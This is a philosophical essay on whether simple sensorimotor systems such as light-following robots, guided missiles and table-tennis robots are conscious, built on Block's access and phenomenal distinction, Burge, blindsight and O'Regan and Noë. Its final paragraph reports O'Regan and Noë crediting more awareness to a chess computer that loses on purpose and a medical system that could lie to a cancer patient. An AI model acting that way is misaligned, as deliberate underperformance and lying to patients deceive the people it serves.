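# Consciousness in simple sensorimotor systems: access criteria and phenomenal criteria

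## The question and the distinctions it needs

A sensorimotor system is an animal, a machine or a part of either whose sensory input guides its movement and whose movement changes its input. A simple example is a small robot with two light sensors at the front and two rear wheels, each driven by its own motor. Each sensor is wired to the motor on the opposite side, and the more light the sensor receives, the faster that motor turns. If a lamp is ahead of the robot and a little to the left, the left sensor receives more light than the right one, so the right wheel turns faster and the robot swings left until it faces the lamp. It then drives toward the lamp, speeding up as it gets closer. The question is whether the robot sees the lamp.

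The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg described machines like this in *Vehicles*, a 1984 book of thought experiments. Smart (2020), in *Planet Braitenberg*, traces the paths of two of them, one heading towards a light source and the other away from it. Lecture notes from Sarah Lawrence College call the approaching vehicle "aggressive" and the avoiding one a "coward", and anyone who watches them move will want to use similar words. But their wiring explains everything they do. *Braitenberg Vehicles explore Reality*, from the Institute of Neuroinformatics, illustrates this with a picture in which different wiring produces opposite behaviour. Lifelike movement is therefore weak evidence that a machine has anything like sight.

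The question of whether sensory guidance amounts to perceptual consciousness arises for guided missiles, robots that play table tennis, bees, and the parts of the human brain that steer the hand without the person noticing. Some philosophers hold that it does only if the information reaches something that weighs options or forms plans. Others look for felt experience, however the system uses the information. They disagree partly about the facts and partly because they use "consciousness" to mean two different things.

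### Two meanings of "conscious"

Phenomenal consciousness is felt experience. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is when you taste coffee or have a toothache. The philosopher Ned Block, who gave the distinction between phenomenal and access consciousness its usual form, concedes in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness* (1995) that he cannot define phenomenal consciousness without circularity. He says we can only offer rough synonyms and point to examples.

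Access consciousness is a state's being available for reasoning and for the rational control of action and speech. A woman who sees her bus coming can decide to run, tell the person next to her, or conclude that the strike is over. What she sees is available to her for all of these, and that makes her state access conscious. (Block's exact definition has three conditions, not all of them necessary.)

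Access and experience usually occur together in human life, which is why one word covers both. Block compares this to seventeenth-century experimenters in Florence, who used a single term for heat and temperature. When they judged "degree of heat" by whether a source could melt paraffin, source A came out hotter than source B. When they judged it by how much ice a source melted in a given time, B came out hotter. Both results were correct, because the first test measured temperature and the second measured heat. "Is the robot conscious?" may likewise have one answer for access and another for experience.

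An access criterion tests for consciousness by checking whether sensory information is available to reasoning, planning or report. A phenomenal criterion tests for felt experience, or for some feature that supposedly produces it. Access can be strict, meaning free use in reasoning and rational control, or loose, meaning any influence on what other parts of the system do. The robot with crossed wires already has loose access, since its sensors influence its motors.

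### Five grades of sensory guidance

Sensory guidance can take many forms between the robot's crossed wires and the woman at the bus stop. We can distinguish five grades by making a few changes to the robot. This division is for convenience, and someone with other purposes might choose different grades.

As it stands, the robot has a fixed reflex. Let *e* be the difference between the readings of its two sensors. The robot turns towards the brighter side at a rate *ke*, where the number *k* depends on the wires and motors. Turning changes *e*, so there is a feedback loop through the environment, but *k* stays the same however *e* changes.

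The next version of the robot adds feedback control tuned to its own movements. A small processor stores how much *e* normally falls for each degree of turn it commands, say two units. This is a sensorimotor contingency, a lawful relation between a system's movements and the resulting changes in its sensory input. On a waxed floor, the wheels slip and a command to turn ten degrees lowers *e* by ten units instead of twenty, so the processor doubles *k*. The robot will now steer well on floors its builder never tried, but it still uses the light only to turn toward the lamp.

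A learned response requires a different change to the robot. Suppose a blue lamp hangs over a charging station and a red lamp over bare floor, and the robot has a rule that strengthens whichever connection was active just before its battery level rose. At first it drives to either lamp, but after enough runs it drives to the blue one and ignores the red. If we then fill its battery by cable before a run, it still drives to the blue lamp, though it doesn't need a charger, because the connection is still strong. Only a series of runs without any gain in charge will weaken that connection.

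That robot shows why "learned" and "flexible" need separate words. A response is learned if past experience shaped it, and flexible if present circumstances can redirect it. People have plenty of responses that are learned but rigid. Block recounts an extreme case observed by the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield, some of whose epileptic patients had seizures while walking, driving or playing the piano and carried on in a mechanical, routine way. Playing the piano takes years of practice to learn, but during a seizure these patients did it without flexibility.

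To change its choices when its goals change, the robot needs two records that it can combine. One holds what each lamp leads to, which is the charger for blue and, we now suppose, a cool patch of floor for red. The other holds the robot's current needs, based on its battery level and motor temperature. The first time its battery is full and its motors are hot, the robot heads for the red lamp without retraining. Psychologists test animals for this ability with outcome devaluation. They train a rat to press a lever for food, then either let it eat its fill of that food or make the food unpleasant to it. They then check whether the rat presses less before it has had a chance to learn that pressing now brings something it does not want.

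At this grade the response is no longer wired. A response is wired if, at any given moment, a sensory state has one fixed effect on action, regardless of the system's goals or what else it detects. The reflex, the tuned controller and the learned response are all wired. Training changed the blue light's effect on the robot, but the light still had only one effect at a time. The goal-sensitive robot can approach the same light, avoid it or not respond.

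The line is not perfectly sharp. A builder could take the robot with the learned response and add a switch that cuts off its sensors whenever the battery is full. The robot would pass the full-battery test but fail if its goal changed in any other way, so it has a reflex with two inputs. A harder test would change the value of the outcome in a new way. For example, the robot could learn, in another room with no lamp in sight, that the charger overheats its motors. If it then avoids the blue lamp at the first opportunity, the full-battery switch cannot explain why.

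A behaviour's reputation is also an unreliable guide to its grade. Brembs (2016) describes experiments suggesting that insects make a value-based decision before they approach a light, although moths circling a lamp are the stock example of a rigid response. Such a decision would make the behaviour more than a fixed reflex. Whether it amounts to goal-sensitive choice depends on how quickly the insect adjusts when approaching the light becomes more or less valuable to it.

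The last case is using the same information to plan for several goals. This robot enters the lamp's position on a map. It can use that entry to plan a route round the table to the charger, take a bearing for the door, keep its camera out of the glare, or send the charger's location to a second robot. It compares routes before it moves. This is practical reasoning, which means choosing what to do by relating information to goals and alternatives, with or without words. The goal-sensitive robot, with two lamps and two needs, does a little of this. The planning robot does it freely enough to have strict access by most people's standards. Block remarks that access comes in degrees and kinds. Goal-sensitive choice is the obvious borderline case, because the robot's response is no longer hard-wired but its use of the information is still far from free.

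None of these alterations is described in terms of experience, so an engineer could build all five robots without taking a view on whether any of them feels anything.

### Registering light and perceiving a lamp

"See" also suggests that the robot perceives a lamp in the room and does more than react to the light that lands on it. The philosopher Tyler Burge has worked out this difference in most detail. His account in *Origins of Perception* (translated into Portuguese in Barcellos (2026), *Tradução do original "Origins of Perception"*) begins with the registration of information. A state registers something if the two vary together, usually because one causes the other and often because the correlation serves a biological function. Plants register light in this sense, and a water pump registers the water level. A perceptual state must also have conditions of accuracy as part of its nature,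 so it can be right or wrong about the surroundings, and scientists have to mention its accuracy or error to explain it.

Burge's mark of perception is perceptual constancy, the capacity to represent a thing or property as the same even when the sensory stimulation it causes varies a good deal. A square tile looks square from directly above and from an angle, although it casts different shapes on the retina. This capacity matters because stimulation alone does not determine what is out there. For example, light from a small lamp weakens with the square of the distance, so a lamp of strength 100 at one metre and a lamp of strength 400 at two metres give a robot's light sensor the same reading, 100. A robot that merely turns towards the stronger light cannot tell the lamps apart, and does not need to for that task.

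Burge discusses a nearly identical case, in which an organism turns right when its right side receives more light than its left, and can reach the source by repeating the turn. Bacteria, paramecia and moths steer like this by light or darkness, and salmon follow a series of chemical cues back to their spawning grounds. These organisms respond to the strength of the stimulation and its place on the body, which Burge counts as registration without perception. He says the same of many cases of path integration, such as an ant that wanders out by a winding route and returns almost in a straight line by keeping a running total of its steps and turns. Conditioning does not turn registration into perception either, since all organisms adapt by habituation or conditioning. On this account, the robot with the fixed reflex does not perceive the lamp, and training it to prefer blue would not make it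 do so.

If the robot rolls half a metre forward, the nearer lamp's reading rises from 100 to 400, while the farther lamp's rises from 100 to only about 178. A processor could use this difference to assign each lamp a steady strength and a distance as the readings changed, though it would sometimes get them wrong. That is at least a candidate for constancy, and the processor's output could still drive a single fixed turn of the wheels. Wired guidance is therefore compatible with perception, at least as far as constancy goes. Burge finds constancies in bees and spiders, though he denies that they have beliefs.

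In *Debate on Unconscious Perception* (Phillips and Block 2016), Ian Phillips points out that Burge has a second condition for perception, that the state must belong to the individual and not merely to, say, its visuomotor system. The usual sign of this is that the content is available to "central, coordinating agency". It is hard to say what would count as central agency in a robot with one sensor circuit and one response. If the condition requires a choice among responses, the wired robot fails it even with constancy, and the test for perception becomes close to an access criterion. If coordinated movement of the whole body is enough, the robot may pass.

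Whether perception requires constancies is disputed. In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), Burge calls them "certainly sufficient" for perception but only conjectures that they are necessary, according to the review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*. Ganson, Bronner and Kerr challenge this conjecture with distance vision in *Burge's Defense of Perceptual Content*. The visual system can work out depth from small differences between the two eyes' images. This looks like a clear case of perception, but they argue that the mechanism is not a constancy mechanism and does not in principle depend on one. Burge answers by counting "distance constancy" among the constancies. They object that psychologists recognise no such kind, and that not every stability in what someone sees is a constancy. Their objection counts against using constancy as a universal test for perception, but it gives little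 reason to think the light-following robot perceives, since the robot has no mechanism for recovering distance.

Even if Burge's mark of perception is right, it doesn't show whether a creature is conscious. On his account, human smell is largely registration, and the painfulness of a pain seems to involve no constancy, though the ability to locate the pain often does. Yet smells and pains are among the plainest examples of felt experience, so a creature might feel without perceiving in his sense. Burge also believes that perception occurs without consciousness. Burge (2014), in *Perception*, cites evidence that bumblebees achieve some colour constancy in the retina, with almost no processing, at a stage where consciousness could hardly have arisen even if bees are conscious. He concludes that consciousness is neither necessary nor sufficient for perception.

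G. E. Moore took perceiving to be a way of being conscious, much as being red is a way of being coloured. *Unconscious Perception Reconsidered* (Phillips, 2018) defends the hypothesis that whatever meets the conditions for perception by an individual is also conscious. That hypothesis needs an argument, so we should ask separately whether a system perceives and whether it is conscious.

### What a criterion can be

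Much of the trouble in this area comes from the word "criterion", which has at least four meanings. A criterion can be a definition, as when availability to reasoning is called a criterion of access consciousness because that is what the term means. It can be a necessary condition, without which there is no consciousness, or a sufficient condition, which guarantees it. It can also be evidence, which makes consciousness more likely without being part of what consciousness is.

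Suppose someone shows that the light-following robot cannot use its sensor readings to plan. If availability to planning is necessary for experience, the robot has none. If it is only sufficient, the robot might still have experience, just as a man who is not in Paris might still be in France. The absence of such availability is some evidence against experience, but how much depends on how often experience occurs without it, which is the point in dispute. People who can reason about what they see are normally conscious of it. This observation supports at most a sufficient condition for consciousness, so it does not establish that reasoning is necessary or that whatever cannot reason is not conscious.

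Definitions can also decide the question in advance. Phillips complains that some psychologists define perception as the extraction of information from light, deliberately leaving out experience, and then report that perception can occur without consciousness. That definition may work well in the laboratory, but it cannot settle whether perception in the ordinary sense is always conscious. Similarly, anyone who defines consciousness as availability to reasoning will conclude that the wired robot has none, without learning anything new about the robot.

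Evidence is what most working scientists have, and verbal report is the commonest kind. For Block, the ability to report a state is often the best practical guide to access, but he does not make it a necessary condition, since he wants to allow for access consciousness in chimpanzees. For experience the position is worse. In the exchange with Phillips, Block says that there is no well-confirmed theory of the scientific nature of consciousness and no agreed criterion for it, so any experiment relies on assumptions that are themselves open to question. He does not despair over this. There is no scientific proof that a reader is conscious of the page in front of her either, and there are still good reasons to think that she is. (Laboratory papers also use "criterion" in a technical sense, for the strength of signal at which a person will answer "yes, I saw it". That is a fact about how people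 respond, and it will matter for human vision.)

### What is left to ask about a wired system

Strict access to a sensory state means being able to use it freely, but in a wired system each sensory state has one fixed use. A wired system therefore lacks strict access to its sensory states by definition, though it trivially has loose access. The substantive question is whether it also lacks experience.

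Burge holds that every kind of consciousness, including access consciousness, presupposes phenomenal consciousness: an individual can't be conscious in any way unless some of its mental states are phenomenally conscious, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* explains. If he is right, a planning robot without any experience would not, strictly, have access consciousness. But his view gives no reason to think that a system without access consciousness also lacks experience. Block expressly declines to assume this. He describes a conceivable case, not a known one, in which brain damage has destroyed an animal's centres of reasoning but left the basis of its experience intact.

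To go further, researchers need to connect experience to a feature they can look for where there is no access. In *Consciousness, accessibility, and the mesh between psychology and neuroscience*, Block asks how anyone could tell whether there is experience inside a module, a specialised part of the mind whose workings are closed to the rest. The obvious method is to start with people who are fully confident of what they experience, find the kind of neural state that underlies it, and then look for the same kind of state inside the module. This is a reasonable plan for part of a human brain and perhaps, with more guesswork, for a bee. The robot has no neurons, so researchers would first have to decide whether the neural state matters because of what it is made of or because of what it does.

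## Access consciousness and what counts as being available

Access consciousness depends only on what a state does in the system it belongs to, so we can look for it in a robot without first settling whether it matters that the robot is made of silicon. In the planning robot, the circuit that registers where the lamp is sends its output to the map, where it is available for any route the robot might consider. If an engineer moved that circuit, in the same electrical state, into the robot with crossed wires, its output would only turn the wheels, and most people would say that the state was no longer access conscious. How much of the surrounding system a state needs before it counts as available depends partly on the definition of access consciousness, and Block has given more than one.

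### The 1995 definition

Block first defined a state as access conscious if, because someone is in it, a representation of its content is poised for use as a premise in reasoning, for the rational control of action, and for the rational control of speech. The content is what the state represents, for example that a bus is coming. "Poised" means ready for use, so the person doesn't have to be using the content at the time.

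A premise is a piece of information that combines with others to give a conclusion. Block calls contents that combine freely "inferentially promiscuous," a phrase he borrows from the philosopher Stephen Stich. The woman at the bus stop can combine "a bus is coming" with what she knows about the strike, her sister's travel plans, or the fact that her purse is at home, and reach a different conclusion each time. The light reading in the crossed-wire robot doesn't combine with any other information.

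The word "rational" is the main restriction in the clause about action, and Block included it because of blindsight. People with blindsight have damage to the visual cortex and report seeing nothing in part of their visual field, yet they respond to stimuli there better than chance. If an experimenter shows such a patient a line and makes him guess whether it is vertical or horizontal, he often guesses right. Information about the line therefore partly controls what he does, and even what he says. Block wanted a notion of access that excludes such guesses, though he admits that this is a choice, with "no right or wrong here". Block doesn't spell out what makes control rational, but his examples suggest that the person's goals and other beliefs must be able to affect how they use the information.

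Speech is the least important of the three uses. The three together are sufficient, but Block treats speech as optional so that chimpanzees can qualify. In his 2007 article, he adds human cases. A completely paralysed patient can't report anything. People with profound global aphasia have lost language, but they can see, feel pain and make clear what they want. Someone with both conditions couldn't report anything either, but that is no reason to think her conscious states would disappear.

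The clause about reasoning might also exclude too much. If premises have to be built from concepts, and dogs lack the relevant concepts, then a dog's pain could never be access conscious. Block mentions a revision, adapted from a suggestion by Martin Davies and Glyn Humphreys, that counts a state as access conscious when its content would be available for reasoning and control if the animal had the concepts. The crossed-wire robot still wouldn't qualify, because giving it the concept of a lamp would leave its sensors connected only to its motors.

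The phrase "in virtue of" excludes a state that makes its content available only by way of another state. If the blindsight patient hears himself say "vertical" and believes it, he can then reason from the fact that the line is vertical. Block says that the original visual state is still not access conscious, because the patient got that premise by listening to himself. Similarly, if a robot's planning module used a camera to detect that the wheels had turned left and inferred that there was a light on the left, that would not make the light sensor's state access conscious.

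### The thirsty patient

In 1986 the psychologist Anthony Marcel remarked that a thirsty blindsight patient will not reach for a glass of water in his blind field. When asked, patients can often point to an unseen object or shape their hand to grasp it. The visual information can therefore guide the patient's hand when someone prompts him, but he can't use it on his own to satisfy his thirst.

Marcel and several philosophers, including Owen Flanagan, used the example to argue that consciousness has a function. The patient is not conscious of the glass and does not act, so they concluded that consciousness must help people use what they perceive in voluntary action. Block thinks this argument confuses experience with access. If we take the patient's word for it, he has no experience of the glass, but he also has no access to the information about it. The lack of access is enough to explain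 why he doesn't reach, because the information is never combined with his desire for water. The lack of experience therefore doesn't show that experience normally performs this function.

The main objection is that the patient's lack of experience and lack of access may be connected. In a commentary printed with Block's article, Anthony Atkinson and Martin Davies defend the everyday view that experience explains access. For example, I can report my pain and act on it because I feel it. On that view, the patient lacks access because he lacks experience, and Marcel was right. Block accepts that this reasoning would not be fallacious, but he calls the view a bold hypothesis. The thirsty patient can't confirm it, since he lacks both experience and access. The view also wouldn't justify inferring missing experience from missing access, because Atkinson and Davies themselves expect that cutting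 the links to reasoning and report could leave an experience in place without access.

The example is also weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Block grants Marcel some "poetic license" because blindsight patients seem to perceive shapes too poorly to pick out a glass. The psychologist Norman Dixon suspected that few thirsty patients had been studied near a glass of water. A fairer test would use a target that the patient can reliably detect when prompted, and check whether he ever acts on it unprompted.

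### The superblindsighter

Block then imagines a "superblindsighter", a patient who has trained himself to guess without prompting, until information from the blind field just comes to him. He announces that there is a horizontal line on his left although he doesn't see it, much as some people know the time or which way is north without any perceptual experience of it. He can use this information to reason, act and talk. When asked to compare his two fields, he says that there is something it is like to see an X in the sighted field but nothing it is like to know about an X in the blind field.

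If this story makes sense, access without experience is at least conceivable. Block does not say that superblindsighters exist. He followed up several reports of trained patients who looked a little like them, but none led to an actual case. He finds this striking and takes it as a sign that access and experience are closely related in reality.

Daniel Dennett, in his commentary, argues that Block has mistaken a difference in degree for a difference in kind. The superblindsighter learns from his blind field that there is an X, but not its colour, size or typeface. Dennett thinks the patient says that detecting the X isn't like anything because he learns so little about it. Dennett would test this by making the two fields equally rich in detail. If the patient could tell at a glance that the X in his blind field was bright orange, in Times Roman italic, about two inches high, on a blue-green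 background with a grey smudge on one arm, and still denied having any visual experience of it, Dennett would wonder what was wrong with him. If instead the sighted field were reduced until the patient could tell only that it held an X and not an O, it would be hard to know what he meant by claiming to have visual experience in that field but not in the blind one.

Block answers that experience can contain very little information. Some legally blind people can tell apart only a few degrees of light and dark, much as anyone can with closed eyes, and there is something it is like for them to do so. This is a good reply to part of Dennett's case, because if people with so little information still report experience, a lack of information alone can't explain why the superblindsighter denies having any experience. It is a weaker reply to the example of the orange X, where Dennett doubts that rich,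 effortless, unprompted knowledge of how something looks could ever come without experience. Block concedes that rich content may in fact be sufficient for experience in humans, though not by definition.

Block's own qualifications raise another difficulty for the example. He says that the superblindsighter's perceptual state is access conscious, and not just the thought it causes. But the information becomes available when it pops into the superblindsighter's thoughts, and Block refused to count the ordinary blindsight patient's visual state as access conscious because it made its content available only through another state. He could reply that ordinary seeing also informs reasoning through beliefs, and that hearing oneself guess is a much less direct route. Deciding which routes are too indirect would require the analysis of "in virtue of" that he declines to give.

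Even if the case of the superblindsighter is coherent, it shows only that "access" and "experience" differ in meaning. The philosopher Jennifer Church points out in her commentary that the concepts of water and H2O can differ and still pick out the same thing. A theorist could therefore accept that the case is coherent and still hold that consciousness in the actual world is a kind of access.

### From "poised" to "broadcast"

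Global workspace theory is the best-known theory of this kind. The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed it in the 1980s, and the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and his colleagues developed a version for the brain. As Block describes it, perceptual systems supply representations, and other systems consume them in order to report, reason, evaluate, decide and remember. A shared store, the workspace, connects the suppliers to the consumers and holds only about four items at a time. When a representation enters the workspace, it is broadcast to all the consumers, which can use it without further processing. The theory identifies a representation's being conscious with this broadcast. In Dehaene's version, long-range neurons carry the signal from sensory areas at the back of the head to workspace areas at the front. Everything else in the brain stays unconscious, including information that could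 enter the workspace if the person attended to it.

Baars defends identifying experience with access by comparing similar conscious and unconscious processes. A reader who fixes on one letter of a page can report it, remember it and act on it. She can do none of this with letters at the edge of her vision, although her brain processes them well enough to aim her next eye movement. Baars adds that evolution is unlikely to have produced two nearly identical organs, one useful and the other merely personal. Block objects that Baars sets out to explain experience but delivers a theory of access. The comparisons show that people report experience where they have access, but we should expect this if the two are identical, if one causes the other, or if people can't report experiences they have no access to.

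Block adopted the word "broadcast" after Atkinson and Davies pointed out that being poised is a disposition, like being fragile, whereas a toothache is something that happens. In *Some Concepts of Consciousness*, a revised abridgement of the 1995 article, Block accepts the criticism and requires a representation to be broadcast before it counts as access conscious. The systems that receive it must be able to reason with it freely and use it directly for the rational control of action, which for Block includes reporting.

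The change affects real cases. Suppose you are deep in conversation and realise at noon that a pneumatic drill has been running outside for some time. Church argued that the noise was accessible all along, because you would have noticed it sooner if it had mattered more, and it may already have made you speak louder. Under the new definition you had no access until noon, when the information was actually sent out. (Whether you felt the noise before noon is a separate question.)

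Access consciousness remains partly dispositional, though. Block notes that being in the workspace is partly actual, because the representation has arrived, and partly potential, because the consuming systems can use it without further processing. Information in blindsight fails this second condition because the patient has to guess before using it.

David Chalmers suggested a shorter definition, "directly available for global control", which has the advantage of covering creatures whose forms of control differ from ours. Block objects that it covers too many creatures. A slug has some machinery for controlling whatever resources it has, and he doesn't think this alone should give it access consciousness.

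### One consumer, three consumers and a planner

None of these definitions specifies how much a consumer has to do. In a wired system, the sensory state *s* alone determines the response *r*, so *r* = *f*(*s*). Training may replace *f* with another function, but the response still doesn't depend on the system's current goals, *g*, or on everything else it registers or remembers, *b*. Rational control requires something closer to *r* = *f*(*s*, *g*, *b*).

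Only the crossed-wire robot's steering uses its light reading, so the reading has loose access but not strict access. Flanagan proposed a notion close to loose access, "informational sensitivity", which counts the blindsight patient as having access to what he guesses about. Block replies that a Freudian unconscious wish affects behaviour through slips and dreams, so it would be conscious in Flanagan's sense, and we would lose what Freud meant by "unconscious". The philosopher Gilbert Harman's example of a bodily representation of stomach acidity raises the same problem. The representation helps to regulate digestion, but nobody would call it conscious for that reason. If any influence counts as access, the only states without access are those that have no effects.

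If the same reading also sounds a buzzer in bright light and closes a shutter over the robot's camera, the robot has three consumers but no planner. Its response has three parts, but *s* still fixes all three, so the robot is as wired as before and has no strict access. It has loose access through each consumer. Chalmers's definition, at least as Block reads it, would count this robot too, because the signal directly controls every resource the robot has. It would also count the robot with one consumer, if steering is all that robot can do. The workspace theorist has to decide what "broadcast" means, because the signal goes everywhere in the robot but reaches nothing that evaluates, decides or reasons.

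In the last version, the reading goes only to a planner, which compares routes and then operates the wheels, buzzer and shutter according to what the robot needs. If the battery is low, the robot approaches the lamp. If it needs to photograph the door, it closes the shutter until it has turned away from the glare. This reading has strict access even though the planner is its only direct consumer. A state with three wired consumers can lack strict access, and adding more of them would never change that.

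Counting consumers is unreliable because the count depends on how someone draws the diagram. The steering is one consumer if we treat it as a unit and two if we list the motors separately, but the robot behaves the same either way, so no number of consumers can mark the boundary of access. A large number may still be evidence of access, since a brain that sends a signal to many places often does so because it uses the signal flexibly.

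Block sometimes comes close to the loose reading. He says that a distracted driver's access consciousness of the road may be diminished but can't be gone entirely, or the car would crash. This follows only if steering a car requires rational control. Penfield's patients drove mechanically during seizures, which suggests that some steering doesn't. A distracted driver may well keep strict access to the road, but we can't conclude this just from the fact that he doesn't crash.

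Access can come in degrees even if the number of consumers doesn't matter. Block says that ordinary blindsight patients have poor access because they need prompting, the superblindsighter has medium access, and normal central vision gives high-quality access. Peripheral vision also gives medium access. If you wave a coloured object near your ear, there is a position where you can see it move but can hardly tell its colour or shape. Access can vary in both detail and range of use. The superblindsighter has little detail but can use it for anything, while a robot might have a detailed map that it can use only to plan routes. It isn't obvious which has more access, and there may be no single scale on which to compare them.

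The lower limit is vague as well. George Graham, another of the commentators, describes an imaginary patient, modelled on a real case, who can't recognise a colleague's face but whose skin response picks out the right name. Graham asks why this should not count as a small amount of access, since arousal can prepare a person to act, and he can't see where Block sets the threshold or how. A wired response falls below any threshold that requires goals to affect how a system responds. But the battery switch described earlier, which cuts off the robot's sensors when the battery is full, lets one goal affect the robot's response in one way, and any number set for how many more such effects it needs would be arbitrary.

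Block wants the notion of access that best mirrors experience while describing only information processing. He says that if blindsight patients have no experience of what they guess about, their states should not count as access conscious, and he excludes the slug on similar grounds. This is a sensible way to choose a definition, but because Block fitted the strict standard to existing judgements about who has experience, a wired robot's failure to meet it is not independent evidence that the robot feels nothing.

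## The sensorimotor theory, the guided missile and the table-tennis robot

A theory that explained why experience occurs might let us check our judgements about who has it, which Block's strict notion of access can't do. O'Regan and Noë (2001) propose such a theory in *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness*. It starts from sensory guidance simple enough for a missile and adds conditions until the result is supposed to be seeing.

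The experimental psychologist Kevin O'Regan and the philosopher Alva Noë were dissatisfied with the search for a brain process that produces visual experience. Even if researchers found that people see consciously whenever certain neurons fire in step, 40 to 70 times a second, we would still want to know why this rhythm produces experience when similar rhythms elsewhere in nature do not. O'Regan and Noë argue that the search is misguided because seeing is something a whole animal does by exploring its surroundings, relying on its grasp of how its movements change what reaches its senses.

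### From contingencies to mastery

Some sensorimotor contingencies depend on the sense organ. When your eye turns, the image on the retina slides and distorts. When you blink, it goes blank, and when you walk forward, it expands. Blinking has no effect on sounds, but turning your head changes the delay between a sound reaching one ear and reaching the other. O'Regan and Noë think these differences make seeing unlike hearing.

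Other contingencies depend on the object. A coin casts a narrower ellipse on the retina as it tilts, which surprised a patient who had been born blind and had just gained his sight. If your eye moves along a long enough straight line, the stimulation stays the same, even if someone has scrambled your optic nerve. The brain could therefore recognise straightness from the effect of movement, without having anything straight inside it.

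O'Regan and Noë explain mastery of these contingencies with the example of a missile homing in on an enemy aeroplane. When the missile turns left, the target's image shifts to the right, and when the missile slows down, the image shrinks. Suppose the missile turns five degrees to the left and the image moves seven degrees to the right. Five of those degrees come from the missile's own turn, so only the other two show that the aeroplane has moved across its path. The guidance system must separate the two, or it will respond to the missile's own movements as if the aeroplane had moved. A system that does this is "tuned to" the contingencies of tracking aeroplanes, or has mastery of them. If the guidance system breaks down, the camera may still take in the image, but the missile no longer uses it properly.

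What counts as mastery depends on the system's purpose. The same device in a fairground ride might need to lunge and brake in ways that would ruin a missile. O'Regan and Noë add that even the broken guidance system has "a kind of ineffectual mastery". In *Knowing what?*, the philosopher Daniel Hutto (2005) objects that we could just as well credit the broken missile with sound mastery of different contingencies, the ones that describe what it actually does. We call it broken only because we know what its designers wanted. For animals, biological function can take the place of a designer's purpose, but having a function doesn't imply knowledge, since lungs have a function they can fail to perform and even healthy lungs don't literally know how to breathe.

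Hutto's criticism matters for machines because "mastery" sounds like a modest kind of understanding, but in the missile it amounts to working as designed. The missile's responses are well tuned but still built in, like those of the light-following robot that adjusts its steering to a slippery floor.

Seeing an object also requires using your mastery of its contingencies at the time. You have learned the contingencies of thousands of kinds of object, but you don't see them all now. When you see a bottle, your brain is relying on its knowledge of what would happen if your eyes moved up to the neck or down to the label. A missile might likewise store a tracking program for each type of aeroplane and run only the one that fits the aeroplane ahead.

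The sensorimotor theory doesn't require people to move in order to see. Several critics pointed out that paralysed people can see perfectly well. O'Regan and Noë reply that experience requires knowledge of how movement would affect the senses, and a paralysed person can have this knowledge if she once had some control over what she saw.

### The talking driver

The missile meets every condition so far. To introduce the one it fails, O'Regan and Noë describe a driver talking to a friend. The sky is blue, the car ahead is red, and there is oncoming traffic. The driver's brain is tuned to all of this, and he uses some of it to steer and adjust his speed. But he is absorbed in the conversation and doesn't notice the colour of the car. They say that, with respect to the things he doesn't notice, he is no different from an automatic pilot. He becomes aware of the colour if he thinks about it, mentions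 it, or lets it influence a decision.

According to the sensorimotor theory, an animal or machine must exercise its mastery of the relevant sensorimotor contingencies, and use that exercise for thought and planning, to be visually aware of something. This is an access criterion, and it appears strict.

O'Regan and Noë don't accept that an access criterion leaves out experience. They compare seeing with driving a Porsche. What it is like to drive one consists in how the car surges when the driver presses the accelerator, how it takes corners, and his confident grasp of all this, rather than in a special flutter in his mind. Seeing a red wall, they argue, likewise consists in things the perceiver does and knows how to do, such as moving her eyes over the wall and being ready for how the incoming light will change. They therefore accept that experience has a character, but reject phenomenal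 consciousness if it means an inner quality left to explain after we have described everything the perceiver does and knows how to do.

The driver example illustrates this view but doesn't give it much support. Someone who separates experience from access can say that the driver experienced the red car but didn't think about it. If he can't tell us afterwards what colour the car was, that is consistent with either account.

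In a commentary printed with the article, the psychologist Susan Blackmore objects that meditators can stop all thought, planning and overt action without losing their vision. O'Regan and Noë reply that their theory allows for contemplative seeing, since it doesn't require movement. But Blackmore's meditator has also stopped thinking and planning, which the theory does seem to require. They could answer that she only has to be able to use what she sees. That would make it harder to explain why the driver is unaware of the red car, because he could name its colour if his friend asked. Later in the article they make this point themselves, and describe the distracted driver as somewhat aware. Whether he is unaware of the colour or partly aware of it depends on whether awareness requires him to use the information or only to have it available.

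They generally answer such cases by saying that awareness comes in degrees. A driver at a traffic light may not notice that it is red, yet realise because of it that he will be late. Another may notice the red but miss the unusual shape of the light. This plausibly describes people, who are aware of some features of a scene and not others, but it is less clear what a degree of awareness means for a machine that does only a little planning.

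### The table-tennis robot

The philosophers Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio admire most of the theory, but their commentary describes an apparent counterexample to part of it, a good table-tennis robot. The robot uses visual input, learns its own sensorimotor contingencies, and uses this knowledge to pursue simple goals, such as winning, but not by too many points. They say such a robot would meet every condition that O'Regan and Noë set, and table-tennis robots already existed. Yet it seems implausible that the robot has even a modest visual experience. They suggest that the theory might explain how visual experiences get their particular contents without explaining why there is any experience at all.

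The robot's odd goal makes it a much better example than the missile. It should return an easy ball gently when leading 10–3 but smash the same ball at 9–9. Its response depends on the score as well as the ball, so the robot is not obviously hard-wired.

Clark and Toribio don't give enough detail to show how far the robot has moved beyond wired control. It might have two fixed sets of strokes and a switch that selects the gentle set whenever it is more than five points ahead. That would be another reflex with two inputs, like that of the robot with the battery switch. Or it might predict where each stroke would send the ball, estimate the effect on the score, and choose accordingly. It would then be doing a small amount of practical reasoning, and it would be hard to deny that its mastery served planning.

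O'Regan and Noë agree that the robot, as described, is probably not conscious. They say their theory predicts this, because the robot is far too simple to have the kind of perceptual consciousness we usually attribute to animals or humans. It lacks background capacities, which they say include intentions, thoughts, concepts and language. Its sensorimotor mastery is also presumably crude compared with that of an animal, whose every movement affects its senses in very complicated ways. But they think that if a robot mastered its sensorimotor contingencies and used that mastery to deal with the world "in a thoughtful and adaptable way", we would have to grant it at least primitive visual experiences.

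One could defend this reply by claiming that there is no experience below a certain point and that the table-tennis robot is below it. But then we need to know where that point is. O'Regan and Noë can't easily make language the requirement, since they mean their theory to cover animals and mention language use as a requirement only in humans. Thoughts and intentions are better candidates, but a robot that compares strokes before choosing one arguably has simple versions of both. The reply includes no account of what such a robot would still lack.

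O'Regan and Noë seem to have only a difference of degree in mind. In a note to the original article, they write that machines are aware to precisely the extent that they can plan and behave rationally. They would grant a higher degree of awareness to a chess computer that lost on purpose to avoid upsetting a child, or to a medical system that could lie to a cancer patient about his condition. By this rule, a table-tennis robot that plans a little is slightly aware, and the missile isn't aware at all because it doesn't plan.

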